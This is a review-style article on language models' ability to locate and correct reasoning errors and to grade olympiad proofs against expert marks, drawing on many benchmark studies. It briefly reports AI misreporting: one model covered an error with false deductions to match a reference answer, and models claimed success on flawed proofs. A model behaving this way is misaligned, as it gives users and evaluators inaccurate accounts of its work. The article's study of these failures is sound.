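On every task, restarting from the error's true location corrected more wrong answers than restarting from a random location, which shows fairly clearly that knowing where the error is helps. So PaLM 2 could often produce a correct step where it had first produced a wrong one.

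But this is a weak sense of "fixing", because the model only draws another sample and doesn't have to identify what was wrong. Even with the error's location, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The location also reveals that an error exists, and the procedure uses this information when it rules out the old step. A control that revealed that an error existed but not where would have separated these two kinds of help.

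The random restarts are only a partial control. On all tasks except the brackets, they achieved roughly half of the gain from restarting at the true error location (46% to 59%). Some of them hit the true location by chance, which Tyen and colleagues note is more likely in short traces. A restart from any earlier step also makes the model rewrite the faulty one. Because the control includes some real repairs, the table probably understates the value of knowing the location compared with a restart that leaves the error in place.

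The percentages for finding and fixing errors also aren't directly comparable, because the two tests have different chances of success by luck. With written reasoning, PaLM 2 gave the right location for 55.7% of the object-tracking traces, and it corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers when given the location. The higher percentage for finding doesn't show that finding is easier.

Finally, as the paper acknowledges, the tasks are artificial. A faulty step in word sorting usually has a correct replacement that fits the steps before it, but a faulty step in a proof often does not. In the flawed proof about primes, the error is in step 3, but repairing it requires a different $N$ in step 2, even though step 2 is correct. Resampling step 3 would help only if the model abandoned the $N$ it already had. The result therefore suggests that better error location would be useful for proofs, but it gives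 little indication of how hard the repair would be.

An imperfect locator can still be useful. When Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying quality, gains exceeded losses on most tasks at an accuracy of around 60 to 70%. They also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate errors, testing it each time on a task left out of its training. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the level at which the simulated locators helped on most tasks.

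Later work suggests that describing an error to a model can help more than showing it where the error is. *MMErroR* (2026) gave models that handle both images and text 200 questions together with flawed reasoning. Seeing the flawed reasoning alone hardly changed how often the models answered correctly. Marking the wrong step helped modestly, and naming the type of error helped most.

### Finding errors with the solution in hand

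If a model misses errors because it can't solve the problem, giving it a correct solution should help a lot. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this with six models on two sets of wrong solutions. One set has 1,002 student attempts at grade-school problems, and the other has 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, written by a language model. The models had to name the first wrong step without help, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the wrong solution.

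The same grader first made the corrected version by rewriting the student's solution with the reference as a guide. It kept the student's method and changed only what was necessary. The table shows how often four of the graders located the error exactly.

| Grader | Student attempts: no help | Reference | Corrected version | PRM800K: no help | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
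| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A reference solution helped most graders, but even with one, GPT-4o misplaced more than half of the errors in PRM800K. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to poor alignment between the student's solution and the reference. In one problem about the number of kitchens on a space station, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown $x$, while the reference takes three and uses no unknown. Few of their steps correspond, so the grader can't compare them line by line. A corrected version of the student's solution has nearly the same steps as the original, so it is easier to see where the two diverge.

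Here the model repairs the solution first and then uses the repair to find the error, which reverses the order in which Tyen and colleagues studied the two abilities. This works only if the repair actually fixes the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the student's error in its "corrected" version and added false deductions further down, so that the final answer matched the reference. In one such case, the model got the faulty step right when it solved the problem on its own.

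Whether a model could solve a problem was also only weakly associated with whether it located the error. The type of error mattered more. Graders tended to place misreadings of the question much later in the solution than they occurred, presumably because the steps that follow a misreading can look sound. The experiment didn't include any reasoning models, and because all the solutions were wrong, it can't show how often a reference solution would prevent a false rejection.

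Some errors are hard to find because finding them requires part of the work of fixing them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares two ways of spoiling a proof in which each step rewrites part of a formula by a stated equation. In one, the step cites an equation that doesn't apply, and the mismatch is visible in the step as written. In the other, the equation applies but the result is wrong, so the grader has to work out the correct result and compare. The paper found that models had more trouble pinpointing the wrong results than the equations that didn't apply.

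### The same error in someone else's words

In all these tests, a prompt told the model to look for errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own output as readily as the same error from someone else. In one condition, a user's message contained the question and a wrong solution. In the other, the model's reply began with the wrong solution, and the model continued from there. When the question was $1+1$ and the wrong solution was "The answer is 3", one model corrected the user but ended its own reply without correcting the error.

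Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of right final answers when the error is the model's}}{\text{share of right final answers when the error is the user's}}.$$

It is 0 if the source of the error makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, it averaged 64.5%. Appending the single word "Wait" to the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The average shares of right final answers were:

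| Problems | User's error | Model's error | Model's error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| MATH problems with a model's natural errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui also used traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer for 99.6% of the flawed object-tracking traces when they came from a user, but for only 9.6% when they appeared in its own reply. Nobody told it where the errors were. The test counts only the final answer, so the model may sometimes have ignored the trace and solved the problem from scratch.

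The test behind the 64.5% figure mostly measures whether a model starts checking without being asked. A wrong solution from a user calls for a response, but nobody asks the model to check its own reply. A grader is explicitly asked to check a proof in its prompt, so the blind spot may not carry over to grading, even when a model grades its own proof.

The errors in the main experiment also came from outside the model, and Tsui inserted them into its reply. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The models recovered the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so presenting a model's own errors as a user's seems to help only a little. Most of these errors were probably beyond the model's ability to notice or repair, regardless of who appeared to have made them.

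### Explanations for the blind spot

Tsui's main explanation is that training data contains few examples of self-correction. In five common instruction-following datasets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics. It had therefore probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematics.

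In a second experiment, Tsui measured how two small models' internal activations differed between an error in a user's message and the same error in the model's reply, then shifted the activations towards the user-message pattern as the model wrote. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was still far higher (65.2%) when the error really was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, so it must work largely in some other way.

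Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one weakness of this design by asking the model to check its reasoning in every condition. They left a false claim in the model's own thoughts, then repeated it word for word as a user message, tool output or stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, presenting the claim in at least one of these forms significantly raised the share of explicit corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false claim in its own thoughts, but rejected it 93% of the time when a user message repeated it.

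The repetition also helps by singling out the false claim, which gives the model a specific statement to examine, much as PaLM 2's procedure had a specific place to restart. Chen and colleagues tested this on one model by marking off the claim with brackets or tags that named no speaker, and they attribute part of the increase to this separation alone. Each setting had only 30 trials. Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and these responses scored nothing, so the results measure whether models report errors more than whether they overcome them.

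A more ambitious attempt at an explanation came in July 2026. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) model how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as it writes. They summarize the growth by a number $\rho$ and claim that the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. A marker such as "Wait" is supposed to overcome it if the marker's strength $\kappa$ satisfies

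$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This rule doesn't work where the theory predicts a blind spot. When $\rho \ge 1$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so every marker with any strength passes. Petrova and Vejsiu reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite inequality before asserting this one. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but the individual rates it lists (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. Tsui's training experiment remains much better evidence about the cause.

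### Reasoning models and harder problems

Finding errors is now less of an obstacle on the 2023 tasks than it was. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the error-finding half of BIG-Bench Mistake on reasoning models. The table compares some of these models with GPT-4's 2023 results on whole traces.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | gpt-oss-120B | o3 |
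|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

OpenAI's o3 locates errors with an average accuracy of about 84%, well above the 60 to 70% at which Tyen and colleagues' simulated locators became useful. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may have saturated the test. Tsui found the blind spot to be small or even negative in reasoning models. Von Recum and colleagues didn't test correction with the error's location given, so there is no comparable figure for how much the location would still help.

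Reasoning models also recover well from a single bad step. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open models partway through a solution, altered a step and let them continue. In most cases recovery was close to perfect, including from false steps and invented facts. However, the experiment used only problems that every model had already solved.

Models have more trouble recovering from long wrong arguments. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted entire lines of reasoning from a weaker model that ended in a wrong answer. Performance dropped severely, and a prompt to think again recovered only part of the loss. The models were also much worse at judging the same reasoning from outside than at solving the questions themselves. But Yang and colleagues had instructed them not to solve the question when judging,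 which ruled out an obvious way to find the error.

Stronger models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their own mistakes, either. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper hypothesizes that the stronger model makes fewer shallow errors, so its remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, comparisons of self-correction between generations of models are misleading unless all the models are tested on the same errors.

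The best evidence on the graders of 2026 comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 107 of the solutions contained an error. Eight graders, from the older Qwen2.5-72B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step. When they weren't given the right answer, they located that step exactly in only 26% of the flawed solutions on average. Fable 5 was much better than most at noticing that something was wrong, but it still passed 27% of the flawed solutions and rejected 4% of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23% of the flawed solutions and rejected 18% of the sound ones.

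Yeadon and colleagues then gave the graders the correct final answer. The share of flawed solutions in which the graders found no error fell from 38% to 17%, but the share in which they located the error exactly rose only to 38%. The share in which they blamed a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. Nearly all the benefit was in solutions with wrong answers, where a mismatch with the correct answer shows that there is an error somewhere. In the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the graders didn't detect more errors and may have detected slightly fewer.

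The exact-location figures are low partly because the location is disputed. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately debated all 237. When the physicists and the models both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both agreed with the final label, the graders located the error in 38% of cases without the answer and 63% with it. A similar difference between judging steps and finding the first error appears outside mathematics and physics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests graders on the work of tool-using agents, the best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located only 65.8% of first errors.

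The gap that Tyen and colleagues described has largely closed for short, mechanical tasks, but on hard problems a grader often correctly rejects a solution without locating the error. A system that starts revising at the step its grader flags would often keep the original error and rewrite sound reasoning that depends on it.

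## Model grades compared with expert grades on olympiad proofs

A competition mark covers a whole proof, so a grader must find each error and judge how serious it is. Olympiads are convenient for testing this because new problems appear every year, the seven-point scale is well established, and former contestants can mark the same proofs for comparison.

### Three graders on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

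Petrov and colleagues published one of the first such comparisons in March 2025 and later added newer models. Eleven models each wrote four proofs for each of the six problems, 264 proofs in total. The four experts who marked them had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two experts marked each proof independently. They didn't know which model had written it, except for five models added later.

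The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the experts wrote one for each problem. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$ once the odd number $n$ is large enough. A formula for each digit earned one point, rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound earned three, and the bound itself earned two. Choosing a large enough $n$ earned the last point, but only if the proof also showed that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits.

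Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of those seven models' 168 proofs earned full marks. The models claimed success in all but a few proofs, and two of the exceptions were o3's attempts at Problem 2. Dekoninck and colleagues found the same habit in a much larger sample, where models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 flawed proofs, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

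The models o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then marked the same proofs. Each had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example marking. The table gives the average total, out of 42, for a set of six proofs.

| Proof writer | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
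| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

Petrov and colleagues report that graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The 22 comes from the last row, where o3-mini's own proofs earned 0.9 from the experts and 19.5 from o3-mini. The factor is so large mainly because the expert score is so small, about 3.5 points out of a possible 168 over all four attempts. If the experts had given one more point per set, the factor would have dropped to about 10, although o3-mini's marks would have been almost as wrong as before.

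The difference in points is a better measure. On average, o3-mini gave each set 14 points too many, Claude 3.7 gave 13 too many and o4-mini gave 5 too many. Some over-marking is hard to avoid here, since any error in grading a proof that deserves zero points makes the grade too high.

A more telling problem is that o3-mini's totals correlate only weakly with the experts' (0.18), so subtracting 14 points from each would not correct them. It gave its highest total to QwQ-32B, which earned 1.2 from the experts, and a lower one to DeepSeek-R1's May version, which the experts ranked first. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation falls to about 0.01. For Claude 3.7's totals, the correlation is 0.29. Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation played a part, because Flash Thinking and Grok 3 often wrote chaotic solutions or several at once, whereas QwQ's were often simpler.

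o4-mini came much closer, with a correlation of 0.65 and nearly the same total as the experts for the best proof writer. Its largest errors were on the proofs of o1-pro and o3-mini, which like o4-mini are OpenAI models.

The prompt may have made all three graders more generous. Its example of a graded solution was complete and correct and received full marks, so the prompt didn't show an expert deducting points.

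### Pass or fail in the Open Proof Corpus

In June 2025, three months after the first version of that study, Dekoninck and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave graders 292 proofs from their Open Proof Corpus, 36% of them correct, and asked only whether each proof was correct. A later revision added newer graders such as GPT-5.

| Grader | Accuracy, one check | Accuracy, majority of five checks |
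|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

For comparison, the agreement between human judges mentioned earlier was 90.4%. A grader that rejected every proof would score 64% on this test, so Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6% is rather weak, and GPT-4.1 did worse than rejecting everything. GPT-5 did clearly better, with about 31 mistakes compared with the 105 that rejecting everything would produce.

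Accuracy sets only an upper limit on how many of these mistakes were false acceptances. If all 31 of GPT-5's mistakes were on flawed proofs, of which the test set has about 187, its false acceptance rate would be 17%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The human figure comes from a different sample, the roughly 500 proofs in the whole corpus that two people marked, so the comparison with GPT-5 is less direct than it looks. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because the test proofs were drawn at random from the corpus. They are probably right, though 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, compared with 36% in the test set. About a fifth of the double marking also took place in a pilot phase, while the team was still refining its instructions, so agreement under the final instructions may be slightly better. In any case,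 the sampling error on GPT-5's score is about 3.5 points either way, so a gap of 1.1 points means very little.

Agreement with one human label also isn't the same as being right. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong and $a$ the grader's true accuracy. If their mistakes are independent,

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If $e$ is about 5%, an agreement of 89.3% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 94% for GPT-5, compared with 95% for a single human judge. The independence assumption is doubtful because a subtle gap can fool several readers, and because the judges worked with a list of possible faults from o4-mini after the first several hundred proofs. The team found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini once they had these lists, which is somewhat reassuring. Most disagreements between judges arose because one had overlooked an error, so the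 human judges, too, probably erred mostly by accepting flawed proofs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier study, which had few problems, used older models as graders and set them the harder task of marking on a scale. They also credit the considerable effort they put into clear prompts.

Newer graders explain a good part of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies tested o4-mini, which was by far the best of three graders in the first and middling in the second. The second has no published scores for o3-mini or Claude 3.7, the two graders that did badly in the first.

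The inflated marks in *Proof or Bluff?* don't translate directly into a false acceptance rate. The totals o3-mini awarded average 18.7 out of 42, or 3.1 points per proof. It could have reached about that average by giving 3 points to every worthless proof, in which case each mark would be 3 points too high but each proof would still fail. It could also have given full marks to 45% of the proofs and nothing to the others, which would make its pass-or-fail verdicts very unreliable. The totals alone don't show which of these happened.

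The two sets of proofs also differed greatly in quality. The experts' marks for the 2025 olympiad total about 202 points, so at most 29 of the 264 proofs (11%) could be complete. A grader that passed everything would be right on at most 11% of those proofs but on 36% of the corpus's test set. The same leniency therefore lowers a grader's accuracy more on the olympiad proofs.

### Partial credit

Two studies from October 2025 examined marks for individual proofs and help settle which kind of over-marking is common. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark two collections of solutions. The first has 385 solutions by twelve models to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, with the marks experts gave them for the MathArena website. It includes only a small random share of the MathArena solutions that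 earned no marks, because there were so many. The second has 90 of Gemini's own solutions to problems shortlisted for earlier IMOs.

Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini differed from the experts' marks by 2.32 points on average on the MathArena proofs. A grader that gave every proof the average mark would have been off by only about 1.87. Yet Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts', because marking every proof too high by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation. Gemini almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that had made no progress, but it distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. This kind of over-marking is harmless because a worthless proof that gets 3 points still fails.

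Mahdavi and colleagues explain the pattern by the difference between rejecting a proof and giving it a fair mark. A grader can reject a proof by finding one serious gap, but a fair mark requires knowing how far the proof is from a complete solution. That is hard if the grader can't complete the proof's argument itself, even if it can solve the problem another way.

A five-step procedure gives the grader more help. Gemini groups known solutions by approach, picks the group closest to the submitted proof, breaks that solution into its main ideas, divides seven points among them and marks the proof against the resulting scheme. On the MathArena proofs, the best version of this procedure reduced the average error from 2.32 points to 1.26. Adding a similar reference solution without a marking scheme reduced it only to 2.27, so most of the gain on these proofs came from the scheme. Averaging several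 marks from the same grader brought no consistent gain, so the improvement did not come just from using more compute.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this more systematically. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and five experts marked the proofs using the schemes as a guide. The table shows each grader's average error in points and, in brackets, how far its marks were above or below the experts' on average.

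| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

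Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every grader was too generous. A marking scheme corrected most of this for the stronger graders. Adding a reference solution to the scheme made all of them more generous again. For o3, which had become slightly too harsh with the scheme alone, this shift happened to offset the harshness almost exactly.

Most of the excess points went to weak proofs. Without help, o3 scored proofs that the experts had marked between 0 and 2 an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs that the experts had marked between 5 and 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with help than without it. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that an unaided grader can't tell how much progress a proof has made. Mahdavi and colleagues give the same explanation.

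Giving graders a reference solution made little difference to their accuracy in the pass-or-fail test on the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, and neither change was significant. So a known solution and a marking scheme seem to help a grader mainly with deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves, and much less with noticing the flaw.

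ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues found, runs o3 five times with both kinds of help and takes the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, and 77.7% were within one point. Two experts marking the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

ProofGrader can accept flawed proofs even with an average excess near zero, because harsh marks offset generous ones. In a manual inspection of 50 proofs with large grading disagreements, the team found that ProofGrader sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as small gaps in the justification. Marking schemes can therefore introduce a weakness, since a bluffed proof can earn points for each part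 of the expected outline it includes.

ProofGrader also worked from the same marking schemes as the experts, an advantage that a grader in ordinary use would lack. Its accuracy dropped when the team replaced these schemes with newly generated ones, even though one set came from the same model and prompt as the originals.

Finer marks help when choosing among several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and let different graders pick the best. Experts gave an average of 2.48 points out of 7 to the proofs picked by a pass-or-fail grader and 4.14 to those picked by ProofGrader. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. A pass-or-fail grader gives the same verdict to adequate proofs, excellent proofs and any flawed proofs it wrongly passes. But finer marks may not help much without a marking scheme. When Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight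 of its own proofs, a seven-point scale did about as well as pass-or-fail verdicts. Choosing proofs this way raised the share that were correct from 26% to 36%, while comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%.

### Accurate averages from inaccurate marks

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that their grader's scores for whole models correlated with experts' scores at 0.93 to 0.96. But when they asked models to sort single proofs into four categories of quality, the models were right only 44% to 54% of the time.

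ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains a reference solution and marking guidelines. The team at Google DeepMind used it to mark 840 proofs, 60 from each of 14 publicly available models, and compared each model's average grade with the average the experts gave it. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

The low accuracies come from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that Google's internal models wrote for the harder problems. The graders saw only the problem and the proof. They chose between "correct" (7 points from the experts), "almost" (4 to 6), "partial" (1 to 3) and "incorrect" (0), with roughly equal numbers of proofs in each category, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time and o3, the most accurate, 54.0%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal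 level at the 2025 IMO was right 50.2% of the time, but its average error was the smallest, at about 1.3 points.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose the experts' average scores for the models have a standard deviation of $s$, the grader's error on one proof has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each average covers $n$ proofs. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the correlation between the two sets of averages is about

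$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}.$$

On the harder problems, the experts' averages have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If a grader's marks were typically off by 2 points, its averages over 30 proofs would still have a correlation of $1.1/\sqrt{1.21 + 4/30}$, or about 0.95, with the experts' averages, because the errors mostly cancel. Errors of that size would make a single mark almost useless for deciding whether to trust a particular proof.

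The formula also shows that the correlation depends on how much the compared models differ. If they differed only half as much, the same grader would have a correlation of about 0.83. This may be why ProofAutoGrader's correlation fell to 0.87 on 170 of Google's internal systems, which were probably more alike than the 14 public models. Uniform leniency doesn't lower the correlation, so a grader that gave every proof exactly one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

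Luong and colleagues also attribute the gap to the reference solution and guidelines that ProofAutoGrader had and the graders on IMO-GradingBench did not. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from averaging by running ProofAutoGrader with a reference solution on the single proofs of IMO-GradingBench. The grader chose the right category for 59.4% of proofs, compared with 44.3% for the same model without the reference, and the average error fell from 2.1 points to 1.2.

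Many of these mistakes are harmless for a pass-or-fail decision. Merging the "incorrect" and "partial" categories raises accuracy to 73.5%. The false acceptances are more serious. When 6 or 7 points counts as a pass, ProofAutoGrader passed 31.7% of the proofs that experts failed and failed 6.2% of the proofs that experts passed. Rounding marks to 0, 1, 6 or 7 may explain a few of the false acceptances, since a 5-point proof that the grader rightly calls "almost" correct counts as a pass. But Dang and colleagues note that experts rarely gave marks between 2 and 5.

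Final answers are much easier to check than proofs. When Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' final answers with known ones, it accepted 1 wrong answer out of 275.

Dang and colleagues designed a much stricter grader for their own system, also based on Gemini 2.5 Pro but without a reference solution. It passed only 17.2% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected 26.1% of the good ones and chose the right category just 28.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. It is the worst grader they list by the benchmark's main measure, yet it has the lowest false acceptance rate of the three for which they report one. If one proof in ten were good, about 32% of the proofs it passed would be good, compared with 25% for ProofAutoGrader. For choosing a grader to filter proofs, the two error rates are therefore more useful than how closely it reproduces experts' marks.

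### Olympiad grading in 2026

Later evaluations suggest that large, expensive models are no longer necessary for grading proofs. In 2026, Grayzel gave graders a reference proof and a marking scheme for each of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders. Three cheap open models (gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemma-4 31B) agreed with the human graders about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. A majority vote of the three was no better than the best one alone. With 200 proofs, an agreement rate of around 85% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a modest advantage for the more expensive models could easily go undetected.

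Dang and colleagues also checked ProofAutoGrader on new proofs. They used it to grade most of their olympiad results, but IMO medallists and other mathematicians also marked one full run from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without seeing ProofAutoGrader's marks. The two sets of scores were highly consistent. This again compares overall scores, so it doesn't rule out frequent errors on individual proofs.

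Other projects save expert time by asking people only about the proofs on which models disagree. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* used gpt-oss-120B to check whether solutions to competition problems were complete and had the right final answer. The team compared its decisions on 200 solutions with those of GPT-5.4 and resolved the disagreements by hand, which gave gpt-oss-120B an accuracy of 93.5%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a flawed solution that both models accepted counts as a correct decision. The task was also easier than grading a pure proof because the final answers were known.

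In *MathArena*, which publishes the results of language models on new competitions, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) considered automated grading insufficient for proofs and had two experts mark every solution.

A lenient grader can now inflate the best models' olympiad scores by less, because those scores are already close to full marks. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 40 out of 42 points (95.24%) in MathArena's test on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A grader that gave every proof full marks would overstate that total by only 2 points. Errors that every grading model misses matter more on harder problems, where more of the proofs are flawed. If people review only the proofs on which the grading models disagree, nobody will check the proofs that contain these errors.

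## Tests with deliberately planted errors

An error that every reader overlooks never shows up in a benchmark built on human marks. One way to avoid this problem is to plant an error in a correct proof, so that the experimenter knows where the flaw is, what kind it is and roughly how many points a grader should deduct. For example, the flawed proof about primes could be made from the standard proof for remainder 3 by changing $-1$ to $+1$ in the definition of $N$ and adjusting the remainders. The original proof serves as a control, since any difference in the grader's verdict must come from the change.

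The main drawback of planted errors is that they may not resemble the mistakes models make, which is why Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors in Hard2Verify. The proof-checking set in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes both planted and natural errors. Labels for planted errors can also be wrong, because a change meant to break a proof may leave it valid.

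### Errors written by a model

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), an early example, used GPT-4o to plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K. Its 6,216 items fall into nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular arguments. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found the alteration correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them, so perhaps one label in thirteen is doubtful.

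People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's combined measure, where random verdicts score 50. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8. Many graders often accepted faulty steps. GPT-4o accepted 42% of them, the Gemini model 50%, and the process reward model RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B 87%.

PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faulty, so some of these accepted steps contain no error. GPT-4o scored 57.0 on redundancy but 72.0 on steps that contradict established facts.

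Song and colleagues also tested whether success on planted errors predicts usefulness. They had seven process reward models each pick the best of eight solutions to competition problems. The accuracy of these picks had almost no relation to the models' PRMBench scores (a rank correlation of −0.05). But all seven models picked correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, a range so narrow that the test could hardly have found a relation.

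### Changing one number

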